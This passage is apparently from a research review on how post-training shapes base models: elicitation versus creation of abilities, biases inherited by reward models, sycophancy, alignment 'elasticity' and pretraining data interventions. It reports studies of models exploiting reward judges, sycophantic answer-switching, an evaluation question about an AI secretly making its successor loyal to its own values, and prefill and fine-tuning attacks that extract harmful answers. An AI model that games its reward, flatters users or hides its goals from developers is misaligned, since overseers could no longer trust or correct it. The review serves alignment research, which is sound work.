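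The trained model nearly always began with "Alright". Making the base model start with that word recovered 35% of the gain, perhaps because it led the model into a more careful style of solution. The later borrowed tokens added more. Most were ordinary changes of wording, and very few were words associated with second thoughts, such as "Wait". Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut its score to 4.5%, so the benefit depended on which word was used and where.

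Selecting responses by reward differs from selecting them by the base model's own confidence. The team tested the simpler theory that reinforcement learning only makes a model favour responses to which it already assigns high probability. They sampled from a sharpened version of the base model's probabilities, which helped somewhat on easier problems but gave no consistent gain on AIME.

With 256 attempts per problem, the base and trained models solved nearly the same share, 61.6% and 61.4%, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. The two combined solved 67.5%, a statistically significant improvement over the trained model but not over the base model. The trained model's choices can therefore be more useful than one would infer from its own pass@256. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that reinforcement learning created reasoning unavailable to the base model. Even where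 the two models' most likely tokens differ, the base model might still have chosen the borrowed token.

### Elicitation and creation

Li and Liu propose to settle such disputes by separating capability elicitation from capability creation. Elicitation makes a behaviour more likely when the model could already produce it in practice. Creation brings a behaviour within practical reach for the first time. "In practice" means within a stated budget of sampling, search and training. Their proposal has four cases:

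| Behaviour before post-training | What would make it reliable |
|---|---|
| The model usually produces it | Ordinary fine-tuning |
| It appears only in many attempts | Selecting and rewarding the rare successes |
| It needs a series of unlikely steps | Search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps |
| It has zero probability | New information or a different model |

The first two cases are elicitation, and the others require something closer to creation. The training method alone doesn't determine which occurs, since supervised fine-tuning can create an ability if its examples come from a stronger model, and reinforcement learning can merely elicit an existing one.

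The proposal works well on a clear case in *Select and Improve*, where Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to do arithmetic with relabelled numbers. In some problems the model had to find the result of a series of steps, and in others it was given the result and had to find the starting number. The model could learn to work forwards, backwards or both ways.

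When the supervised examples used only one of the two methods, reinforcement learning produced almost no improvement on problems suited to the other. When the examples used both methods at random, reinforcement learning quickly taught the model which one to use, and accuracy reached at least 95% on problems longer than those in the examples. Most of that gain came from eliciting methods the model had already learned. Reinforcement learning could also strengthen a single method. The model that only worked backwards improved from 39% to 96% accuracy on long problems suited to that method, but only when reinforcement learning included long problems.

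Combining old skills in a new way is harder to classify. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also gave the model chains of problems in which each answer fed into the next. Reinforcement learning taught the model to solve chains of three to five parts if the supervised examples included two-part chains. Otherwise, it brought no improvement, although the model could solve the parts separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this conflicts with a finding by Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has.

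Other experiments also disagree. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on two mathematical skills separately usually failed at problems that needed both. But *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on two-part problems and found large gains on three-part ones, from 40.3% to 69.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that training on Countdown number puzzles carried over to arrangements of operations that the model had not practised. These successes came from training that already rewarded some combinations, which may explain part of the disagreement. It would not explain Yuan and colleagues' result if their model had no experience of combining the skills.

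Li and Liu's test would classify a new combination of skills by how often the base model produces it. If a model manages each of two independent skills 10% of the time, it combines them in 1% of attempts and has a pass@256 of 92%, so training that makes the combination reliable would count as elicitation. If it manages each skill 1% of the time, pass@256 for the combination is only 2.5%, and the same improvement would count as creation. The combination is equally new in both cases, so the test measures how accessible a behaviour is rather than its novelty.

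A language model has a non-zero probability of writing any proof, but so does a machine that picks letters at random, and nobody would say that machine can do mathematics. Li and Liu avoid this conclusion by requiring a practical budget, but whether an ability counts as elicited or created then depends on the budget. A model with a success rate of one in 10,000 is unlikely to succeed in 100 attempts and almost certain to succeed at least once in 100,000. Reporting how many attempts the base model needs is therefore more informative than saying only that an ability was elicited or created.

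The grammar experiment also gives some reason to doubt the third case. Li and Liu expect that a model will usually need search, tools or intermediate feedback to get through a series of unlikely steps. Abdulsalam and colleagues used ordinary sampling and a reward for the final answer. However, they mixed easier problems with harder ones, and the easier problems may have served the same purpose as intermediate rewards.

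### From checkable problems to values and conduct

All these experiments used tasks with answers that a program could check, and none measured a model's values. A program can rarely check honesty or good judgement. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that scores from reward models and language-model judges are proxies for what developers want, and that a model can learn to exploit errors in those scores during training. For example, it might learn to sound honest to the judge without being honest.

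Reinforcement learning depends on a model's own attempts when it trains conduct, as it does when it trains abilities. If all of a model's responses in a group are equally good, every advantage is zero, just as when they are all wrong. Reinforcement learning therefore cannot directly correct a harmful tendency that never appears during training or that the judge fails to detect, though training on other situations might still change it indirectly.

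For alignment, eliciting existing abilities would often be enough, because base models can already write honest and considerate responses and developers mostly need them to do so consistently. Reinforcement learning is good at improving consistency, but a safe model may need to be extremely consistent. If training cuts the rate of harmful responses from 10% to 0.1%, the model still has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful response in 1,000 independent responses.

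Rare behaviours from the base model may also remain available after reinforcement learning. The ProRL model could still solve 93% of the questions that its base model had solved. This is only loose evidence about alignment training, which deliberately penalises bad behaviour, because ProRL was not designed to remove any of those solutions. Reinforcement learning aimed at other goals may also weaken good motives that a developer instilled in midtraining.

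Another risk is that a model that inherits both good and bad behaviors could learn to use the good ones only in situations like those in its training, much as the arithmetic model learned when to work forwards and when to work backwards.

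## What alignment training leaves in place

A bias in a finished assistant may come from its base model or from alignment training. If a base model's bias no longer shows in the assistant, training may have removed it or only kept it out of the output, in which case later training could bring it back. Researchers have mostly studied these possibilities in separate experiments on different traits, and the answers vary with the trait.

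### Reward models that favour "Love" or "Freedom"

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked whether the choice of language model affects the reward model's scores. They tested ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama, with questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a possible reply, rather than just a sample of answers, so they could identify with certainty which one-token answers it scored highest and lowest.

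In earlier work, members of the team compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Llama to variants of "Freedom". To test how general this was, the team used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into agency (individual goals, such as "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships, such as "friends"). Across 27 wordings of the question, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever instead of the best.

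The difference was moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Communion words were common among the top ten answers in both groups, averaging 5 for Gemma and 3.7 for Llama. Llama's top ten also included an average of 2.3 agency words, while Gemma's included none.

The language models themselves showed the same split. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 of the words as answers. Agency words ranked higher in Llama and communion words ranked higher in Gemma, in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions.

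The team also compared the two models without choosing any words in advance. The formula for the best result of reinforcement learning with a drift penalty also works backwards, so for any two models one can work out the reward that would turn one into the other. It is proportional to $\log q - \log p$, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the two models give to a response. Very rare tokens can have huge ratios that make no practical difference, so the team weighted the result by the average probability:

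$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

If Gemma answers "Freedom" 10% of the time and Llama 40%, its score is 0.35. A token with a probability of one in a trillion in Gemma and one in a billion in Llama has a much larger ratio but scores almost zero because both probabilities are tiny. Among more than 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" was the one Llama most favoured relative to Gemma. "Love" ranked second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

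### How much preference data it takes to close the gap

Publicly released reward models differ in many ways besides their base model, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used identical data and settings for both. On a dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. On another dataset, they varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000. More data reduced the gap, and roughly 100,000 pairs removed most of it.

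Reward models built on Qwen favoured communion even more than those built on Gemma, and they still differed from the others after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models from another team still had a large gap between them after more than 630,000 pairs. However, that team's method includes a penalty that preserves the original model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its preferences.

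These results are consistent with a bias that training can reduce rather than a fixed limit. The preference data may have contained little that bears on agency or communion. If most pairs compare a correct answer with an incorrect one, a bias toward "Freedom" rarely causes an error that gradient descent could correct, much like the box detector in the experiments on artificial cues. Christian and colleagues did not try a smaller dataset aimed directly at the difference. They also used low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small set of added weights and may have kept the models closer to their starting points than full training would have.

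The evidence for attributing the pattern to pretraining is indirect. The controlled runs started from instruction-tuned models, so the attribution depends on finding a matching pattern in the pretrained versions. Gemma and Llama differ in architecture, vocabulary and data, and the experiments do not show which of these differences matters.

An assistant trained with a reward model can inherit values from its own base model and from the reward model's base model. Limiting how far the assistant drifts from its starting point affects only the values inherited from its own base model.

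### Swapping instruction data between base models

Swapping fine-tuning data between models is a more direct way to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did this with two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction datasets that developers had used for each. They fine-tuned each model on each dataset three times, with different random seeds, and tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases.

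Each bias score compares answers to two versions of a question. For anchoring, one version asks what share of a budget to allocate, and the other first asks whether the share should be more than 74%. The score is positive, up to 1, if the irrelevant number raises the answer, and negative if it lowers the answer.

The average distance between two models' sets of scores was 11% smaller if they shared a base, but only 4% smaller if they shared instruction data. An algorithm that sorted the models into two groups without information about their history reproduced the division by base model with two exceptions. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that the biases mainly originate in pretraining.

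The groups overlapped a lot, though. On a measure of separation where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means completely distinct ones, grouping by base model scored only 0.10, and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03. The base models themselves also showed very little of the three biases for which the paper gives scores before and after the original fine-tuning:

| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, fine-tuned | T5, base | T5, fine-tuned |
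|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overvaluing certain outcomes | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Judging valid arguments by whether the conclusion is believable | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| The same for invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Most of the visible bias therefore appeared during fine-tuning, and on two of these measures the two models were biased in opposite directions. After the swap, most versions of OLMo still scored negative on those two measures, and most versions of T5 still scored positive. Itzhak and colleagues attribute this to a "latent bias" that pretraining creates and fine-tuning brings out. The results also fit a less specific explanation, that the base model influences how it responds to instruction tuning without containing anything like the later bias.

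OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the base model's effect does not come from pretraining data alone. Itzhak and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which could again favour the base model. However, they found the same grouping in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned on two instruction datasets.

### Stances that supervised fine-tuning sets

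Stances on political questions seem to depend much more on post-training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on one of two popular datasets. They saved the models at regular intervals and asked the saved versions 550 questions on eleven topics, for example whether a country should stop immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing.

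The base model Llama-3-3B quickly acquired different stances on immigration depending on its training data. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older OpenAI model that often declined to take sides, raised the probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points. This change was nearly complete after 9% of the training. Training on Alpaca, a dataset of synthetic tasks, barely changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised support for immigration by 15 points.

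Bhatia and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning sets a model's values and that later training on preferred and rejected responses rarely changes them. They explain that the two responses in a standard preference pair usually take the same stance, so the pair doesn't teach the model which stance to take. When they built pairs whose responses took opposing stances, preference training changed the model's stance. "Rarely" is somewhat strong even for their results on standard data, where one algorithm raised support on climate change by 27 points.

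The disagreement with the data-swapping experiment may come from what the fine-tuning data contained. WildChat includes contested questions with answers that a model can copy directly. Instruction data rarely include examples that would teach a model to ignore an irrelevant number when it allocates a budget. When the fine-tuning data contain little that bears on a trait, the base model has more influence on it.

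### Partisan structure behind neutral answers

An aligned model that doesn't show its base model's bias may still represent it internally. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) looked for such hidden bias in Llama 3.1 8B by giving the base and instruction-tuned versions 84 unfinished sentences, most of them about politics, history or science.

The base model took whichever side the sentence suggested. It continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", and wrote that Medicare for All would be a disaster. The instruction-tuned model answered both with a neutral summary. The base model could write in many partisan voices, as one would expect of a model that continues documents, so it had no single consistent political leaning for alignment training to remove.

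In earlier work on the instruction-tuned model, Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in its internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. A text's partisan score depends on how far its representation lies along this direction. The base model's scores on the 84 sentences ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, and the instruction-tuned model's from −0.01 to 0.39. One sentence about the conservative Heritage Foundation sets the top of the base model's range, so the fall in the standard deviation, from 0.235 to 0.07, measures the narrowing better.

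Tam then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features, and picked out five that responded to recognisable political arguments. Some of the five were occasionally active in the base model, but none were active in the instruction-tuned model on any sentence. Artificially activating two of these features made the base model's text more partisan but left the instruction-tuned model's text balanced. Tam concludes that alignment training had disconnected the partisan structure from the output but had not erased it.

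The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is mixed. In Tam's earlier study, pushing the instruction-tuned model's activity along the whole partisan direction changed its text and sometimes reversed its stance, so the connection seems weaker or different rather than cut. The partisan score measures only how far the experimenter has pushed along the direction, so it necessarily moved by the same amount in both models when Tam activated a feature.

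Comparing the two versions is also difficult because Tam found the direction in the instruction-tuned model, and the base model may represent partisanship along a somewhat different one. Tam cautions against reading the base model's scores as left or right. The narrowing could therefore be partly due to differences in how the two models represent these sentences. Only about 28% of the features active on a typical sentence were the same in both.

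Post-training can preserve some of a model's internal representations better than others. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du and colleagues (2025) compared base and post-trained models and found that the direction separating true from false statements was very similar in both. The base model's direction could still steer the post-trained model. The direction associated with refusing requests had changed and transferred much less well. This difference is plausible because representing truth helps a model predict much of its pretraining text, while little of that text depends on whether an assistant should refuse.

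### A fault that mostly appears after pretraining

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied it alongside six similar faults, in which an irrelevant fact, a misleading example or a fake earlier answer leads a model to abandon a correct choice. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, they compared base and instruction-tuned versions of five models.

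In four of the five families, the base model almost never switched to the wrong answer. Llama's base model, for example, did so 11 times, and its instruction-tuned version about 5,950 times. These counts probably exaggerate the difference, because *Many Biases, One Circuit* found that base models give few correct answers in chat format, so they have few to switch from.

OLMo-2 allows a fairer comparison because its developers released the model after each stage of training. Gupta and colleagues also calculated rates using only questions that the model answered correctly without the misleading cue. The base model changed its answer on 5.3% of such questions when given the cue, compared with 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. These figures combine a user's suggested answer with other kinds of cue, and they come from a single model's training.

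To look for the fault inside the models, the team also averaged an instruction-tuned model's internal activity on prompts where it gave in and on prompts where it resisted, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. The direction predicted whether the model would give in on datasets that weren't used to find it. Subtracting it from the model's activity restored the correct answer in 7% to 20% of the cases where the model had given in, compared with under 5% for a random direction.

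Most base models gave in to the misleading cues too rarely for the same method to work on them. The team instead gave each base model the same prompts and tested whether its activity predicted which ones the instruction-tuned version gave in on. Some of the predictive accuracy might only reflect which questions were hard, so they repeated the test without the cues and subtracted the result. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the cues improved prediction by 0.01 to 0.09 in the four families. In the instruction-tuned models, prediction was 0.20 to 0.31 above chance.

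The base and instruction-tuned directions were also dissimilar, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 in those families. Gupta and colleagues describe alignment tuning as amplifying a weak signal three- to fivefold and reorienting it. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, OLMo-2's directions closely matched those of the finished model, with a similarity of 0.83.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* traced hint-following largely to attention heads that already did the same job in the base model. This seems to conflict with the finding above, but the two may be compatible, because those heads could be mostly inactive in chat format before fine-tuning. In that case, Gupta and colleagues would see a weak signal, since they measured activity only at the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms. Explicit user suggestions did produce a clearer signal in the base models than the other cues (0.17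 against an average of 0.03).

Someone who tested only OLMo-2's base model would have missed most of the problem. The underlying mechanism may come from pretraining, but supervised fine-tuning made the problem common, so developers could look for the cause in their fine-tuning data.

Of the five, only Qwen2.5 had a base model that gave in more often than its instruction-tuned version. Its developers had used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it, so the base model may have learned an assistant's habits before any post-training. Gupta and colleagues could not test this explanation, but if it is right, a trait found in a modern base model may come from another model's post-training.

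### Post-training and human behaviour

Post-training also changes behaviour that developers probably did not intend to change. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants and measured how well language models predicted each person's responses. Post-trained models did worse than their base models in almost every comparison.

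The average loss was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step. These effects are small, but in the Qwen family they grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though newer base models predict people better than older ones. One possible cause is that post-trained models give less varied answers, while people are inconsistent. Binz and colleagues found that this could not be the whole explanation, because a post-trained model's most probable answer also matched the person's answer less often than a base model's did.

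The losses were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. In reasoning experiments, people often make systematic mistakes that developers train models to avoid. Post-training therefore seems to affect these tendencies, although the experiment cannot show whether it removes what the base model learned about human error or only stops the model from using it. Further training does not have to cause these losses, since a model fine-tuned on some of the psychology experiments became better at predicting what people did in new ones.

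### Resistance and rebound

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that aligned models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour, an effect called elasticity. The paper divides elasticity into resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original output distribution when developers try to align it. Rebound is the tendency of more strongly aligned models to return to their pretrained behaviour faster when later training works against the alignment.

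Their theory treats a language model as a method of compressing text. A token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so better prediction means shorter files. Suppose that a model learns from a large dataset $D_1$, which stands for pretraining, a smaller one $D_2$, which stands for alignment, and a still smaller one $D_3$, which stands for later fine-tuning. Let $k$ be the size of $D_1$ divided by that of $D_2$, and $l$ the size of $D_3$ divided by that of $D_2$. The theorem concerns how the compression of the first two datasets changes as the third one grows:

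$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

Here $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are the normalised compression rates for $D_1$ and $D_2$, and $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pretraining dataset is 1,000 times as large as the alignment dataset, the alignment rate changes roughly 1,000 times as fast as the pretraining rate. A small fine-tuning dataset that changed the pretraining rate by 0.001 bits per token would change the alignment rate by about 1 bit per token. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. If one spring is 1,000 times as stiff as the other, a pull that stretches the stiffer spring by a millimetre stretches the weaker one by a metre.

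The proof assumes that the three datasets are unrelated, that $k$ is very large and $l$ very small, and that the probabilities of different responses follow the same heavy-tailed Pareto distribution in all three datasets. Ji and colleagues say the choice of distribution is the theory's main limitation. The proof also assumes that the model learns from all three datasets together, as if they were mixed, and this matters more for interpreting the result. The theorem does not include the order of training. If $D_1$ were the alignment data and $D_2$ the pretraining data, with the sizes of $D_1$ and $D_2$ unchanged, the theorem would predict that the effects of pretraining would weaken.

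The direction of the effect is also a problem. Ji and colleagues treat a rise in the normalised rate as a loss, but they define the rate as a constant minus the compressed length, so a rise means that the data compress better. This can happen in their model because a mixture dominated by pretraining data predicts unrelated alignment data badly, and adding a third dataset slightly dilutes that mixture. The theorem therefore supports the claim that the smaller dataset is more sensitive, but not the claim that later fine-tuning harms it. Evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

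### What the elasticity experiments measured

To test resistance to fine-tuning, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on three equal parts of a dataset in turn, saving a version after each. They then trained earlier versions on responses written by later ones, and later versions on responses written by earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier responses gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models and three datasets. The difference was sometimes clear (0.159 against 0.202) and sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721).

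A lower loss could have causes other than a pull towards the pretrained state. The later version was trained from the earlier one, so it may have retained the ability to produce those responses. The earlier version's responses may also have been easier for any model to predict.

To test for rebound, the team trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples to continue film reviews positively, then trained them on smaller numbers of negative reviews. The models that had seen more positive examples started out more positive, but they declined faster and ended up less positive than the others. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off. A similar experiment that measured how safe the models' responses were showed the same pattern.

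Ji and colleagues attribute the steep part to rebound and the levelling off to resistance once the model is close to its pretrained distribution. But a simple return to pretrained behaviour would bring all the models to about the same level, so it would not explain why those with the most positive training ended up lowest.

The initial drop was faster in the larger models among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. It was also faster with more pretraining in versions of the small model TinyLlama trained on 2 to 3 trillion tokens, and the team found the same trend between 0.1 and 1 trillion. The theorem would predict the effect of pretraining data, since more data raises $k$. But Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights, including random noise. That sensitivity would make a model lose its alignment training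 faster even if it had no tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour. Larger models may likewise change faster because they learn more from each example.

### Is pretraining special?

If elasticity were a pull towards pretraining, a model's training should be easy to reverse in one direction and hard in the other. Ji and colleagues trained on negative reviews first and then on positive ones, and saw the same kind of rebound as in the opposite order. This is consistent with a pretrained state between the two, but also with a general rule that recent fine-tuning is easy to reverse.

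Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a rule of that kind. In the simplest case, the model gives either one good reply or one bad reply, each a single token, and learning about one prompt does not affect others. If $s$ is the probability of the good reply and $\eta$ the step size, their formula gives these changes in $s$ for one step of supervised fine-tuning:

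$$\text{on good examples: } 2\eta s(1-s)^2 \qquad \text{on bad examples: } -2\eta s^2(1-s)$$

When $s$ is 0.9, a step on bad examples lowers $s$ by $0.162\eta$, while a step on good examples raises it by only $0.018\eta$, so training undoes the good behaviour nine times as fast as it strengthens it. When $s$ is 0.1, the same is true of the bad behaviour. This happens because gradient descent makes bigger corrections when the model's prediction is further from the training example. In this formula, the speeds do not depend on which behaviour came from pretraining.

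The full theory covers longer replies and allows training on one prompt to affect others, assuming the pattern of these influences stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. It predicts a stronger rebound when the model has learned to concentrate on a few very similar replies, and results from experiments with more and less varied training data matched this prediction. The effect could explain why Ji and colleagues' most heavily trained models fell furthest, if the extra examples had made the models' replies more uniform.

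A comparatively small amount of fine-tuning, such as alignment training, can have a lasting influence that no longer shows in the model's behaviour, just as pretraining can. Huang and colleagues aligned a model, weakened the alignment with other training and then aligned it again. The second alignment was faster than the first. They found this for safety, for the tone of reviews, and for the broad misbehaviour that can follow from training on narrow bad examples.

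Preferences acquired entirely in post-training can also be hard to change. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers. They fine-tuned eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different mixtures of the two parties' answers, producing models that ranged from always siding with Republicans to almost always siding with Democrats. They then tried to make each model balanced.

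A second round of supervised fine-tuning brought all eleven models to balance with a nearly even mixture of answers. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on preferred and rejected answers without a reward model, left the models near their original preferences when the data were balanced. Models with an extreme preference needed a clear majority of answers from the other party. When the training included reinforcement learning with GRPO, some models could not reach balance with any mixture. Liu and colleagues suggest elsewhere that GRPO provides little training signal when nearly all of a model's answers are the same, which would also explain this failure.

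None of these preferences came from pretraining, and whether they persisted depended largely on the method the team used to change them. Supervised examples may therefore still overcome a bias that survives preference training or reinforcement learning, so its survival is weak evidence that pretraining has made it permanent.

Pretraining could have a special influence because it comes first, when the network's features are forming, and not only because it is so large. Tice and colleagues' models kept their differences through post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. But few of these examples concerned the behaviour in question, so the result doesn't separate the effect of order from the effect of content. A cleaner test would train two models on the same amounts of the same two datasets in opposite orders, then measure which behaviour each returned to when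 trained further on something unrelated.

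## Changing what is inherited instead of correcting it afterwards

A base model's traits tend to persist through alignment training when the alignment data have little to do with them. Developers can respond by broadening post-training, changing what the base model learns during pretraining, or discarding the old weights and training a new network.

| Intervention | What it changes | What the finished system still inherits |
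|---|---|---|
| Removing or adding pretraining data | Which knowledge and tendencies form at all | Everything learned from the rest of the data |
| Midtraining on chosen documents | What the base model expects an AI assistant to be like | The features and knowledge from pretraining |
| Broader post-training | Which inherited behaviours the assistant uses, and where | The same, plus old behaviour in situations the training missed |
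| Training a fresh network on an older model's outputs | All the weights | Whatever tendencies affect those outputs |

### Adding documents about AI to pretraining

Tice and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training material about AI. They trained each one on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model learned from ordinary text. For another, they used a keyword filter to remove most documents that mention AI, about 9% of the pretraining data. For the rest, they added synthetic documents in which AIs behave either well or badly when the stakes are high.

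Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the 4,174 test questions from essays, podcasts and a textbook on AI safety. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the AI's own values. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions, with about 2,800 documents for each. The remaining 1,503 questions came from the textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. The last column shows results on the questions with matching documents after all the models had the same post-training, with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.

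| Material about AI | Base model | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Good AIs added at the very end | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad AIs added at the very end | 74% | 68% | 43% |

The drop from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions means the model had not just memorised answers to situations it had read about. Still, the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, so the textbook questions do not test generalisation very far.

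A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned option half the time. The base model trained on ordinary text chose it 45% of the time, so it had almost no preference, and it was also the model most affected by the order of the two options. It probably chose the misaligned option that often more because it didn't know how an AI assistant should act, which the added documents taught, than because it tended to misbehave.

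Post-training alone can also produce a lower score than the 34%. Tice and colleagues gave the same test to two public models of similar size, OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-3 7B, which scored 8% and 13% with the same prompt. Those models had more training of every kind, so the comparison is not controlled. Still, their scores make it hard to argue that a developer needs special pretraining documents to get a low score on this test.

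The gains did last through one kind of further training. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and each model stayed near the level it had reached after post-training. The researchers did not see the return towards the base model's behaviour that elasticity would predict.

### Why extra examples of bad AIs sometimes helped

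The model that read about misbehaving AIs throughout pretraining ended at 21%, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to target in post-training. For example, a model that already represents deception clearly could learn to avoid it from fewer examples. The documents may have contributed too, because each one also explained why the AI had rejected the aligned option.

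This explanation does not fully fit the rest of the data. The safety examples in post-training were not aimed at deception or power-seeking, so they gave the model little practice at avoiding either. The model's misalignment rate also fell sharply before post-training, in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of documents about bad AIs had not changed. Tice and colleagues could not find a mistake in their set-up that would explain the drop.

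Timing or quantity must also matter, since the same kind of documents made the finished model worse when they came at the end. The experiment can't separate the two, because the model trained on them throughout got about ten times as many. Each condition also had only one training run, which took about 20,000 GPU hours, so some of the gap between 21% and 34% could be chance. The result is a good reason not to assume that bad examples in pretraining produce a bad assistant, but it gives little support for adding them.

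### Removing data

Filtering the pretraining data is the most direct way to keep a fine-tuned model from inheriting something, since a network can't retain what it never learned. Correcting a model later is less certain to work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

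A model can still work out unsafe things from safe data. To measure this, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, built an artificial medical world. Its training text stated which drugs lead to which outcomes, some of them harmful. They counted only the reverse inference as unsafe, from a harmful outcome to a drug that would cause it. They pretrained small models on different versions of the text, trained them to refuse harmful requests, and then attacked the models.

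The models could still be led to give harmful answers after the unsafe statements were removed from their training data. Writing the start of the model's reply produced harmful answers in 31% of cases, and further fine-tuning on harmless data did so in 43%. The training data still included facts such as "drug B causes heart failure", which let the models answer which drug causes heart failure. Removing every mention of a harmful outcome brought both figures close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%, because safe questions, such as a doctor's question about side effects, can depend on the same facts as harmful ones.

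Li and colleagues propose keeping the hazardous facts in the pretraining text but labelling them. A classifier marks each passage of about a hundred words as safe or unsafe, and the model learns to write these labels as it generates text and to stop after an unsafe one. In the artificial world, this cut the success rates of the two attacks to 8% and 2%, with accuracy at 75%. It also made 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on real text harder to attack. The hazardous knowledge is still in the network, however, so the protection lasts only while the model keeps writing the labels and stopping after unsafe ones.

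Another approach is to keep the knowledge but control where the model stores it. Anthropic has studied a way of pretraining that confines knowledge with both good and harmful uses to particular modules, which a developer can switch off. One of the main obstacles to replacing part of a language model is that nobody knows where the part is, and this method would deal with that. It seems better suited to bodies of knowledge, such as virology, than to a tendency like dishonesty, which could affect answers on any subject.

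Tice and colleagues' filter targeted a tendency, and it worked less well than adding good examples. When they combined the two, filtering lowered the final rate only from 9% to 7%.

### Midtraining on documents about a motive

Adding documents about good AIs only at the end of training worked about as well as adding them throughout, and used a tenth as much text. This is convenient for developers, who can repeat a short late stage many times but can rarely afford to repeat pretraining. However, it is unclear how firmly a motive added so late will hold.

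Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this with an invented job in which the model acts as a dispatcher and chooses which of five ships to send on a trading run. The midtraining documents described dispatchers who either maximise profit or follow a seven-clause charter. After some general instruction training, the team fine-tuned each model on 8,192 example assignments in which both motives led to the same choice, then tested it on assignments where the motives conflicted.

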